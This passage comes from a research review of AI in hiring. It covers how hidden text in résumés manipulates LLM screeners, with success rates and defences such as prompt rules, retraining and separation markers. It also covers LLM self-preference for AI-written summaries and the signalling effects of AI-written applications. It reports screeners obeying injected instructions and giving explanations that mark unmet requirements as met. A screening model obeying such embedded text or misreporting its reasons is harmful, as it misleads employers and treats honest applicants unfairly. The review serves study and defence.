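Most of the highest success rates come from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini with reasoning set to minimal, where every kind of text succeeded more than 80% of the time. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5 mini's rate dropped from about 95% to about 20%. The researchers suspect the cause is OpenAI's safety training, which judges whether the output is harmful, and a favourable job match isn't. That may be right, but it is odd that bare keywords worked about as well as direct instructions. Perhaps almost any added text would have raised the classification, which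 a test with neutral text could have checked.

The low rates are uncertain too. The models ran at their default temperature setting, which allows some randomness. A few classifications would probably have risen on a second run without any manipulation, so the 7% success rate for keywords may be partly noise.

Three people with experience of software hiring also labelled 61 pairings, and all three rejected the candidate in 19 of them. The models rated 5.3% of those clear rejections as potential or strong matches without hidden text, and 42.2% with it. The sample is very small and the averages include the GPT-5 results, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

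#### Two defences and what they cost

Mu and colleagues tried two defences. One adds a rule to the screener's prompt telling it to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The other, called FIDS, retrains the model to detect text that doesn't belong. It uses 10,000 general examples, each with an unrelated instruction inserted, and none contain résumés.

| Hidden text | No defence | Prompt rule | FIDS | Both |
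|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 16% | 8% | 12% | 7% |
| Instruction | 31% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Invented experience | 41% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| False notice about requirements | 81% | 81% | 55% | 41% |

The prompt rule did nothing against the false notice, and even both defences together left it working two times in five.

Both defences also made the screener reject more applicants who had hidden nothing. It accepted 46.2% of unaltered résumés with no defence, 33.7% with the prompt rule, 35.9% with FIDS and 26.8% with both. The combination led it to reject roughly two in five of the applicants it would otherwise have accepted. This makes the success rates in the table harder to interpret, since a screener that rejects more people will upgrade fewer of them whether or not it detects hidden text.

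### Keeping the résumé apart from the instructions

An LLM screener normally receives its instructions, the job description and the résumé as one long text. If the employer's software pastes the résumé after the instructions, the model has no reliable way to tell the employer's words from the applicant's, so it may follow an instruction hidden in the résumé as if the employer had written it.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) presents an open-source tool that separates the employer's instructions from the résumé. Three filters first clean the résumé by keeping only the text a reader would see on the page, removing invisible or disguised characters, and redacting phrases that address the screener. The tool then puts the résumé between markers, and the employer's instructions state that everything between them is material to assess and never a command. It also deletes any copies of the markers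 from the résumé so that an applicant can't end the marked section early.

Barach tested this on 104 synthetic résumés, 72 of which had an added instruction. Half of the instructions used well-known wording, and half were paraphrases written to get past the filter. Barach counted an attack as successful if the screener followed the instruction, raised the résumé's score by more than 10 points out of 100, or moved the résumé into the most favourable category.

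| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Redacting suspicious phrases | 61.1% |
| Keeping only visible text | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Markers only | 0% |
| Filters and markers | 0% |

Barach didn't test a real LLM, so the zeros aren't evidence of how one would behave. The screener in the benchmark is a short program that follows instructions outside the markers and ignores those inside, so the markers couldn't fail. Barach acknowledges this and expects the markers to work only partially with a real model. The comparison among the filters is more informative, though he wrote both the filters and the attacks. The first version also doesn't handle PDF or word-processor files, which is a serious limitation for a résumé tool.

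The tool's detector, whose results depend less on the simulation, found 68 of the 72 altered résumés and flagged none of the clean ones. The four it missed all had a paraphrased instruction in plain view. An applicant can avoid the wording rules by rephrasing the instruction and the concealment rules by leaving it visible, but then any recruiter who opens the résumé can read it.

#### Tests on newer models

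Most of the models in these studies are now old. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 2025. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested three newer models, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, along with GPT-OSS-120B from 2025. The text they added to résumés ordered a favourable decision, claimed that someone in authority had approved an exception, or asked the model to accept weaker evidence.

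With no protection, three of the four newer models frequently followed the hidden instructions. Separating the résumé from the screener's instructions cut compliance from about 96% to below 6% in the best cases. Warning GPT-OSS-120B that the résumé was untrusted was enough to stop every attack. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved greatly when the researchers also replaced every space in the résumé with a marker, which labels the whole text as the applicant's. Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the hidden instructions even with both measures.

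Unlike ResumeShield, this work includes a test on real models, and it suggests that separation is worth doing but needs checking on each model. All four models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. None of these studies covers the leading closed models of late 2026.

### Why do hidden keywords get past these defences?

Separation makes the model treat the résumé as evidence. This doesn't guard against a hidden list of skills or an invented job, because the model reads both as evidence and neither contains a command for it to ignore. Training a model to notice foreign instructions has the same weakness, which may be why FIDS roughly halved the success rate of hidden instructions but cut that of keywords only from 16% to 12%.

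Comparing the extracted text with the visible page does work. ResumeShield's first filter does this for web-style documents, and the hireEZ detectors do it for PDFs. Once the screener receives only visible text, an applicant who wants credit for a skill has to list it where a recruiter can see it and ask about it. Applicants can still lie, and Barach treats visible false claims as a verification problem that his tool can't solve.

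Keywords were also the least effective hidden text in Mu and colleagues' tests. An LLM that reads the whole profile can detect that nothing in the work history supports them. Yet in more than 90% of the résumés that Zhang and colleagues flagged, the hidden text was job-related content with no instruction, most commonly a list of skills. Such a list may do better on a keyword filter, or on a screener that scores the parser's skills field, but none of these experiments tested either kind of screener.

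### Why do recruiters say it doesn't work?

*Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025) presents recruiters' arguments against hiding text in résumés. Mike Peditto, a recruiter and author, says very few companies paste résumés into ChatGPT and ask whether the candidate is good, which is the setup the viral instructions are written for. Even if the AI recommends someone, he says, a recruiter still reads the résumé and decides. He says the recruiters he has talked to almost always reject applicants when they find hidden text. Farah Sharghi, a former Google recruiter, says hiding text suggests the applicant doesn't trust their own experience.

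Employers sometimes find hidden text. *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a chief executive who discovered a hidden prompt in an application for a legal and compliance job. But recruiters only know about the cases they catch. If nobody notices hidden text that gets a plausible applicant onto a shortlist, the recruiter remembers that person as a good applicant.

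Applicants' success stories have the opposite bias. Rumage repeats one from the New York Times about a recent graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from 30 after adding a hidden instruction. If the instruction made no difference, the chance of at least six of those seven interviews coming from the 30 later applications would be about 1 in 200. But if several thousand people tried the trick, a few dozen could expect a result like that by luck, and they are the ones who post about it. The graduate may also have changed her résumé in other ways or applied for more suitable jobs.

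Both sides could still be describing something real, because live hiring differs from the experiments in several ways.

The experiments gave the model the whole résumé, including the added text. A system that first sorts résumés into fields may drop a sentence of praise or an instruction before the LLM sees it. Recruiters also point out that white text becomes visible in the version an applicant tracking system extracts, but a recruiter who opens the original PDF still won't see it.

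A recruiter who reads the shortlisted résumés will probably catch the most blatant cases, in which an applicant lacks a required qualification. The recruiter is much less likely to notice that hidden text has reordered nearly equal applicants, because the one at the top looks suitable and the recruiter may never read the résumé that dropped below the cut-off.

AI explanations can weaken the review further. Roy and colleagues examined 93 cases in which a manipulation in the résumé or in a user's request reversed the model's decision. In all 93, the model's explanation had a new fault, such as marking an unmet requirement as met. A recruiter who relies on such an explanation sees a reason to agree with the decision.

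Among equally qualified applicants, hidden praise usually worked on DeepSeek-V3.2 and rarely on GPT-4o-mini, so two employers using different models could run the same test and reach opposite conclusions. Models also give different results when nobody is cheating. On the same 463 pairings, Mu and colleagues found that a small DeepSeek model accepted 80.3% of candidates and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 19.9%. For many applicants, the employer's choice of model would matter more than any text they could hide in the file.

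It also matters whether the screener gives a score or a yes-or-no decision. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When they asked the same model for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted both versions every time. Hidden text can't help an applicant get a yes that the screener would give anyway, but it could help if the employer ranks everybody by score.

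Nobody has measured how much each of these differences reduces the effect. Doing so would require sending real applications, with and without hidden text, to live screeners and counting who got an interview. Zhang and colleagues couldn't do this with the hireEZ résumés because they came without hiring decisions. The laboratory results show that hidden text can change an LLM's ranking, but they don't measure an applicant's chances with a particular employer.

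## Do AI screeners favour résumés written by AI?

Even an applicant who hides nothing may gain by having an LLM write the résumé if the screener is also an LLM. Self-preference is an LLM's tendency to rate text it wrote above equivalent text by people or other models. The usual explanation is that a model implicitly recognises its own style. The text isn't labelled with its author, but its phrasing resembles what the model would have produced.

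In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether AI screeners favour résumés written by AI. They have since revised the paper and changed several of its figures.

### Two summaries of the same person

The researchers began with 2,245 résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site. Job seekers in 24 occupations had written them before generative AI was in wide use. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé, where applicants describe themselves in a few sentences, and had each of nine LLMs write a new one from the rest of the résumé. The work history, education and skills stayed unchanged.

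Each LLM then saw its own summary and the human one in random order and had to pick the stronger, with no ties allowed. It didn't see the rest of the résumé or a job description.

Both summaries describe the same career, so the candidates are equally qualified. Keeping the quality of the writing equal is harder. The researchers limited the LLMs' summaries to 30–80 words, roughly the middle half of the human range. They used a regression to adjust for measurable differences such as sentence length, tone, punctuation and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. They also paid 18 people to judge samples of 30 pairs. Three of the LLMs picked their own summary every time, even where the human judges thought the applicant's version was as good or better. With 30 pairs per model, though, there can't have been many such cases.

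The bias is the difference between two probabilities:

bias = P(picks its own text) − P(picks the other text)

A model with no preference scores 0, and one that always picks its own text scores 100%. In the regression, a coefficient β measures how much authorship matters once the writing features are equal, and

bias = (*e*^β − 1) / (*e*^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305, so the odds that it picks its own summary are *e*^β, or about ten to one. That is about 91 times in 100, so the bias is 91% − 9% = 82%. This measure is easy to misread. Even the closest follow-up, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), describes the paper's headline range of 67–82% as how often the models chose their own text, rather than the difference between the two rates.

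The middle column below gives the bias when the LLM wrote a new summary. The last column is from a second test, where the LLM only polished the applicant's own summary and was told not to add or remove anything. All percentages are calculated from the paper's coefficients.

| Model | New summary | Polished summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% | 47% |
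| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1% | −6% |

The second test matters because the new summaries often contained more information. In one example from the paper, the applicant's summary says they want a customer service job and describes them as friendly and analytical. GPT-4o-mini's version mentions a degree, two languages, Microsoft Office and a customer satisfaction rate above 80%. A screener that has to compare skills and experience from these two paragraphs alone has good reason to pick the second, whoever wrote it. The regression's measure of overlap with the résumé adjusts for some of this, but probably not all.

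Polishing largely removes that advantage, and the bias for the six stronger models drops to 47–69%. This is still large, but some of it may be a legitimate preference for clearer writing, since an applicant who asks for clearer wording will often get it.

### Its own style, or AI style in general?

The preference was much weaker when both summaries came from LLMs. Before any adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 picked its own summary 84% of the time over Llama 3.3 70B's and 64% of the time over GPT-4o's. GPT-4o picked its own only 31% of the time over DeepSeek-V3's. In the adjusted figures below, a negative number means the evaluator favoured the other model's summary.

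| Evaluator | Rival writer | New summary | Polished summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 12% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −18% | −21% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | −25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | −3% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | 2% | 6% |

Three of the new-summary figures (5%, −3% and 2%) are too close to zero to be statistically significant.

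DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over GPT-4o's. Likewise, Llama and GPT-4o both favoured Llama's polished summaries over GPT-4o's. When both models favour the same text, authorship can't be the main reason. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama were the only pair in which each model favoured its own polished text, by 8% and 6% respectively.

Much of LLMs' apparent preference for their own writing may be a shared preference for AI-written text in general. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, found that LLMs mostly favoured product and paper descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over human ones. A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable extra preference for a model's own output. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), LLM judges preferred machine-written summaries of documents to human ones even when a smaller model had written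 them. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an LLM judge strongly favoured AI-written stories, though human readers found them about as good as the human-written ones.

Self-recognition may still explain part of the effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) review the competing explanations in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. One research group found that models better at recognising their own text also favour it more. Another attributed the bias to judges favouring familiar text, whose next word they can easily predict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested both ideas on tasks such as coding in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Self-preference persisted even among the most predictable texts, and it was stronger when the judge correctly identified an answer as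 its own.

Much of this self-preference may also be guesswork. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) repeated four earlier studies from outside hiring with an extra control. Where a judge had preferred its own wrong answer to a better one, they replaced its answer with a wrong one from a different model. The judges often chose that one too, apparently because they couldn't solve the problem. This accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference. The control doesn't transfer neatly to résumés, which have no correct answer, but a judge forced to choose between two descriptions of the same person is in a similar position.

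The difference between the two explanations matters to applicants because they rarely know which model an employer uses. An advantage that depended on using the same model would mostly be luck, but if LLMs favour similar writing, nearly any mainstream chatbot would provide it. Xu and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they compared human-written summaries only with the evaluating model's own.

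### What does "23% to 60% more likely" mean?

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in the 24 occupations, 30 times in each. In each run, they entered five people twice, once with the human-written summary and once with a summary written by the model doing the screening. That model, which was GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B, then picked four of the ten entries. A neutral screener would pick two of each kind on average.

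The AI screener favoured the AI-written résumés in every occupation. The paper reports that applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in agriculture and automotive work.

The paper doesn't specify whether these percentages are a ratio between the two groups' chances or a gap between their shares of the places, and the two readings give quite different shortlists:

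| Reading | At 23% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of chances | 2.2 AI, 1.8 human | 2.5 AI, 1.5 human |
| Gap in shares of the four places | 2.5 AI, 1.5 human | 3.2 AI, 0.8 human |

If the figure is read as a ratio, human-written summaries in the worst-affected occupation lose half a place in every four to the bias. On the other reading, they get less than one place in four instead of two.

Neither reading gives an applicant's chance of getting a job. The evaluator was again given only summaries, whereas a real screener would normally have the work history too, and no recruiter checked the result. The percentages also depend on half the pool using AI. Suppose ten equal applicants compete for four places, so that each has a 40% chance, and the screener always ranks AI-written summaries first. If one applicant uses AI, their chance rises to 100%. If nine do, each of them has a 44% chance,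 and the one who wrote their own summary has none. As with hidden text, the gain shrinks as more applicants use the tactic, but here the few who don't use it lose nearly all their chance of a place.

### Can an employer remove the bias?

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce self-preference. In the first, they told the screener to judge only the content and ignore whether a person or an AI wrote it. In the second, they took a majority vote among the original screener and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little self-preference.

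The paper's summaries of the results don't agree with each other. Its introduction says the remedies cut the bias by 17% to 63%, and its conclusion says by more than half. An abstract that Xu and colleagues published at a 2025 conference says by over 60%, and gives the original bias as 68–92%. The reductions for each model are clearer:

| Model | Instruction, earlier version | Instruction, revised | Vote, earlier version | Vote, revised |
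|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 26% | 64% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 62% | 69% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | 17% | 56% | 60% |

The vote therefore cut the bias by "more than half" on all three models, but the instruction did so only on Llama and left most of the bias in place on the other two. An employer might as well include the instruction, since it takes almost no effort to add.

The vote is probably less effective than it looks. If the two small models chose at random and the main evaluator picked its own text with probability *p*, the panel would pick that text with probability 1/4 + *p*/2. The bias would fall from 2*p* − 1 to *p* − 1/2, which is exactly half, so random choices would account for most of the reduction the vote achieved. The small models do seem to have chosen almost at random, since neither authorship nor the measured writing features predicted much about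 their choices.

Adding random voters also makes a panel worse at picking the stronger candidate. If the main evaluator picks correctly 95% of the time, adding two random voters lowers the panel's accuracy to 72.5%. Xu and colleagues measured how far the bias fell, but an employer would also need to know how many correct decisions were lost.

Letting the screener declare a tie may be a better approach. When Castleman and colleagues allowed this, Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose between reworded, equally qualified software-engineering résumés 96% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 99% of the time. The same Llama model shows a 79% bias when forced to choose. The comparison is imperfect because LLMs had written both résumés in each of Castleman's pairs. Llama also abstained too often when one candidate was better. Castleman and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini weren't necessarily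 more accurate on résumés that the same model had generated, although this was a test of accuracy rather than preference.

### Do newer models still do it?

The models in Xu's experiment date from around 2024. Pagan and colleagues tested more recent ones, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on cover letters. Eleven LLMs each wrote a letter for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of them also scored the applications from 1 to 10. The evaluators had the job advert and could give equal scores, so the test is closer to real screening than a forced choice between two paragraphs.

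When the evaluators saw only the letter, the choice of writer changed the average score by up to about half a point. When they also saw the CV, the best writer's advantage fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. The largest self-preference with the CV present was 0.22 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had none. For comparison, the evaluators scored well-matched candidates 2.25 points above moderately matched ones on the CV alone.

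Small differences in score can still decide who makes a shortlist. The researchers gave the 25 stronger candidates letters from one model and the 25 weaker ones letters from another, then counted how many stronger candidates dropped out of the top 25. About two dropped out even when all the letters came from the same model. In the worst pairing, the mismatch displaced another 1.8 on average across evaluators, and as many as 3.2 with particular evaluators.

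Measurable features of the writing explained most of the evaluators' preferences. Evaluators gave higher scores to readable letters and to those that closely matched the job advert. Once the researchers accounted for such features, knowing which model had written a letter explained almost nothing more about its score. This supports the view that evaluators favour similar writing, rather than recognising a particular author. A person could also write this way without AI.

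These results make choosing the "wrong" AI tool less of a concern, although applicants limited to small free models on their own computers did worst. Pagan and colleagues included no letters written by people, so the results don't settle whether AI-written applications beat human ones. Xu and colleagues did make that comparison and found a large bias, but it still needs to be tested on current models, with full résumés and a real job description.

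### Is it gaming?

Applicants can use AI to rewrite a résumé without being dishonest. The facts can all be true, and the recruiter sees the same words as the screener. Many applicants only want to write better. Someone applying in a second language, for example, may use an LLM without thinking about how a screener works.

Like honest tailoring, rewriting a résumé with AI counts as gaming if it improves only the score, even when the applicant did not intend to influence the score. It can also make the score more accurate, for example by bringing out a relevant qualification that the applicant had buried on page two.

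An applicant who tests several models to find the one whose writing a particular employer's screener scores highest is also gaming the screener in the ordinary sense, even if every word is true. The tactic is unreliable. In Pagan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's letters were the second most favoured when evaluators were given only the letter, but slightly below average when they were also given the CV. Letters by its successor, GPT-5-mini, did better with the CV than without it. Applicants usually can't find out whether an employer's screener assesses the letter alone or together with the CV.

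When AI changes only the style of a résumé, the employer seems mostly responsible if applicants who wrote their own lose out. The employer chose a screener that rewards phrasing, and it can test for this by submitting the same résumé in several wordings.

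## What happens to hiring when anyone can write a tailored application?

Before LLMs, employers could learn something about an applicant from a tailored application, because writing one took time and some understanding of the work. Economists call this a signal, which is something an applicant does that employers can use to judge ability because it is easier for able people to do. The economist Michael Spence made this argument in 1973, and most later work applied it to education. Galdin and Silbert apply it to job applications in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025).

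Suppose an employer would pay $200 for one programmer's work and $100 for a less able programmer's, but can't tell them apart, so it offers each of them $150. A tailored application takes $20 worth of the able programmer's time, because she quickly sees what the job involves, and $120 worth of the other's. The employer then starts paying $200 to anyone who tailors and $100 to anyone who doesn't, so tailoring raises pay by $100. The able programmer gains $80 by tailoring and the other would lose $20, so only the able one tailors, and the employer is right to pay her more.

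Then an LLM makes tailoring free. Both programmers tailor their applications, so the employer can't use tailoring to tell them apart, and the offer goes back to $150. The able programmer now gets $150, down from the $180 she used to keep after the cost of her time. The other programmer's pay rises from $100 to $150. If the employer has only one job to fill, it picks the less able one half the time.

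A tailored application signals ability only while tailoring costs the able programmer less than the extra pay and costs the less able programmer more than the extra pay. If an LLM cut those costs to $5 and $30, tailoring would still be cheaper for the able programmer, but both costs would be below the extra pay, so both programmers would tailor and the employer couldn't use it to tell them apart.

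### Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post one-off jobs and workers reply with a short proposal and a price. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023 the platform added a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Employers can't see who used it.

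To measure tailoring, the researchers had an LLM grade proposals from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the post and understood how complex the task was. Four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and a proposal got no points for them if it was more than 96% copied from another by the same worker. The total runs from 0 to 18.

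They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and submitting the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged only about a minute and a half, so sending the signal took fairly little effort. Even so, the same worker's proposals scored higher when the worker had spent longer on them.

| | Before ChatGPT | March–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Average time per application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
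| Bid cut equivalent to a stronger proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Bid cut equivalent to a better reputation score | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Before ChatGPT, a worker whose proposal scored one standard deviation higher had the same increase in the chance of being hired as one who bid about $26 less. By 2024 that amount had fallen by 42%. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of each point fell further, by almost two-thirds. Employers still gave tailoring some weight, but much less than before.

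Employers had good reason to favor tailored proposals before ChatGPT. Each extra point in a hired worker's tailoring score was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. By 2024 that link had disappeared. Time spent on the application still predicted a good result, but employers can't see how long a worker took. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer had lower tailoring scores.

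An LLM did the grading, and the later scores may be inflated because LLMs tend to favour AI-written text. This bias probably isn't the main explanation, because a second study of the same platform found a similar decline using a simple count of shared words.

### A simulated market with no signals

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the proposals from it, because a before-and-after comparison can't show whether employers now hire worse workers or separate the effect of lost signals from LLMs' other effects. In this simulation, workers compete only on price, and employers see only the bid and a few facts such as reputation and country.

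In the simulation, where proposals become worthless and nothing else changes, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are model estimates, and nobody has observed such a shift in the platform's actual hiring.

Part of the effect comes from prices. Able workers in the model tend to need slightly more money to take a job, so they do worse when price matters more. Employers can't identify them well from reputation and the other visible facts, which explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. The average winning bid falls by 5%, and employers' savings on pay roughly make up for hiring weaker workers. Workers lose about 4% of their total gains from the market, and the combined loss to both sides is only about 1%.

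The model infers ability from each worker's bid and the time they spent applying, with no independent test. It assumes that effort comes more easily to able people, so a mediocre worker who took longer because they badly wanted the job would count as able. The model also estimates that over a quarter of workers would pay to be hired. The researchers attribute this to workers wanting to build a reputation, which the model leaves out. Finally, the model removes the signal from written proposals completely, whereas employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. The direction of the effect is believable, but the 19% and 14% depend heavily on these assumptions.

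### Who gained from the cover-letter tool?

The second study, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), covers the months around the launch of the platform's writing tool. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so Cui, Dias and Ye could compare how results changed for workers with and without access. The researchers measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post.

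Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, but many workers with access never used it. The estimated effect of using it was 1.36 standard deviations. Using it also raised the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of about 7%.

The callback result is shaky. It was about half as large after the researchers accounted for the release of GPT-4 a month earlier, and it faded after two months. The comparison also counts any callbacks that workers without the tool lost to those who had it, so it overstates how much the tool would help if everyone had it. The effect on hires was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

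Workers who had written generic letters improved most. By the study's estimates, someone one standard deviation above average at tailoring improved about half as much as someone one standard deviation below. The paper also reports a 27% gap between the best and worst writers. This helped weaker writers but made the letters less useful for telling applicants apart. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51%, and the link between tailoring and job offers by 79%.

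Cui and colleagues report that employers turned to workers' review scores instead, though in their data the link between review scores and callbacks grew by only 5% and the link with offers didn't change. Galdin and Silbert's data, which run a year longer, show a much bigger shift, with the value of a better reputation score rising from about $28 to $46. Past reviews are harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers have none, so able newcomers may find it harder to get started if employers rely on reviews more.

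The share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project stayed about the same. Employers could still have hired weaker workers, so the quality of hiring may have fallen.

Workers sent over three-quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button to generate them. An extra three and a half minutes of editing was associated with a 0.31-percentage-point higher chance of getting the job, compared with an average chance of 0.6%. Workers may have spent more time on applications for jobs that suited them, so this doesn't prove that editing helped.

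### Can writing help make hiring better?

In an earlier experiment, writing help raised hiring without any sign that employers regretted it. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) studied nearly half a million people who joined an online freelance platform in 2021, some of whom got a writing checker for their profile. The checker underlined errors and suggested corrections but didn't write anything from scratch. Those who got it were 8% more likely to find work in their first month, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%.

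In the 2023 version of the paper, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton report that employers' private ratings were nearly identical, 8.84 out of 10 with the checker and 8.835 without. If good writing had been a signal of ability, the checker should have let weaker workers pass as better ones, and disappointed employers should have given lower ratings.

That test could easily have missed some disappointment among employers. Only about 7% of the hires in the checker group were extra hires that would not have happened otherwise. If employers had rated those workers a full point lower, the group's average would have dropped by only 0.07, about the same as the margin of random error. The study would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the extra hires were rated around 2.7 points lower.

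Wiles and colleagues explain the result with what they call the "clarity view". Suppose five of ten applicants are able, and their work history shows it, but two of the five write so badly that the employer can't follow theirs. The employer can identify three able applicants but can't tell which of the other seven are able. A writing checker makes all five able applicants easy to recognise. Hiring improves, although the other five lose out because the employer no longer has a reason to take a chance on them.

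An LLM could have the opposite effect on the same ten people. If the employer was judging them by how well they understood the job, and the LLM writes a convincing account of the job for everyone, all ten look able. So it matters whether writing help makes existing evidence easier to read, as a spelling checker does, or produces the evidence itself. An LLM can do either, depending on what the applicant asks for and what the employer is looking for.

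#### An experiment with corporate recruiters

Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026), in *Labor Market Signals*, tested LLM help in a setting closer to ordinary graduate hiring. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. One group could use ChatGPT and got a short lesson in prompting, while the other could not. Two recruiters from the relevant company graded each letter without knowing about the two groups.

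The ChatGPT group's letters scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, with the largest gains among the weakest letters. But recruiters were not detectably more likely to say they would interview the applicant. The letters improved mostly in their openings and closings, while recruiters' interview ratings depended more on the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity, neither of which improved significantly. ChatGPT cut grammatical errors by more than a third but also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

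These were ratings on a five-point scale, and the companies weren't filling real vacancies. The sample was also so small that, within the study's margin of error, ChatGPT could have doubled an applicant's odds of getting a higher interview rating or lowered them by about a quarter. The students used GPT-3.5, a very old model by now, and a current one might write a better paragraph about motivation. When the researchers had ChatGPT grade the letters, it gave higher scores to the ones it had helped write, so a company with an AI screener might have got a different result.

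In a second experiment, 401 recruiters from an online panel each graded five of the letters. Those asked to guess which letters had AI help were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. When recruiters knew which letters had AI help, they didn't mark those letters down, but they gave more credit to good letters written without it. That last finding rests on only four good letters, two of each kind, so it could reflect something particular to those letters.

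Abbas Nejad and colleagues also modeled the graduate job market and estimated that less informative letters reduce total output by up to 0.8%. Like Galdin and Silbert's 1%, this is a small overall loss, although individual applicants could gain or lose much more.

### More applications for every job

When applications are easier to write, people can also apply for more jobs. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average coding job received 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers on the platform get around 60 applications within a few minutes.

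The chance that an application would succeed fell by 55%, so a worker needed to send about 2.2 times as many to win the same number of jobs. Employers didn't read many of the extra applications. Judging by their clicks, they considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and 17 after. An applicant who sees fewer replies has reason to send more applications, which makes the problem worse for everyone else.

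Most of the increase in applications came from more people applying, rather than from each person using AI to send more. The number of workers applying rose by 46%, and applications per worker rose by 23%, even though the later period was about three months shorter. Freelancer.com limits how many bids a worker can send each month, so the increase per worker could be larger on sites without a limit.

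Evidence from outside freelancing is thinner. Cui and colleagues cite a New York Times report from June 2025 that applications on LinkedIn had risen 45% in a year. The figure doesn't show how much of the rise came from generative AI, which many people believe is a major cause, and how much came from a weaker job market or growth in LinkedIn's membership.

It also doesn't show how many applications came from software that finds jobs and applies automatically. On Freelancer.com, about 24% of applications had no recorded visit to the job post before the worker applied. Galdin and Silbert think these workers probably used software to collect the posts. But usable timings were less common before ChatGPT than after it, so this kind of automation seems to be older than LLMs and doesn't explain the increase.

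### Do these findings apply to ordinary jobs?

A freelance coding job may take a few hours, and the employer often chooses from a paragraph, a price and a star rating. A company hiring a permanent employee usually has a full work history and at least one interview, so it still has plenty of evidence if cover letters stop being informative. Applicants for salaried jobs also rarely win by offering to work for less, and price competition was part of what hurt able workers in the simulation.

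Some ordinary applicants are worse off than freelancers, though. A school leaver or new graduate has little work history and no platform rating to replace the letter. If hundreds of them apply for the same job, most will never reach an interview where they could show what they can do, so the first written application may still decide the outcome.

People read the proposals on Freelancer.com, where the platform's ranking ignored the text, and they began giving tailoring less weight within months of ChatGPT's release. An AI screener that scores how closely an application matches the job advert won't make that adjustment unless somebody changes it. It could keep rewarding tailored applications long after tailoring has stopped predicting good work, and a recruiter who sees only the shortlist may not notice. None of these studies tested that, but employers have reason to check whether their screener's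 scores still predict who does well in the job.

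## How do applicants game interviews?

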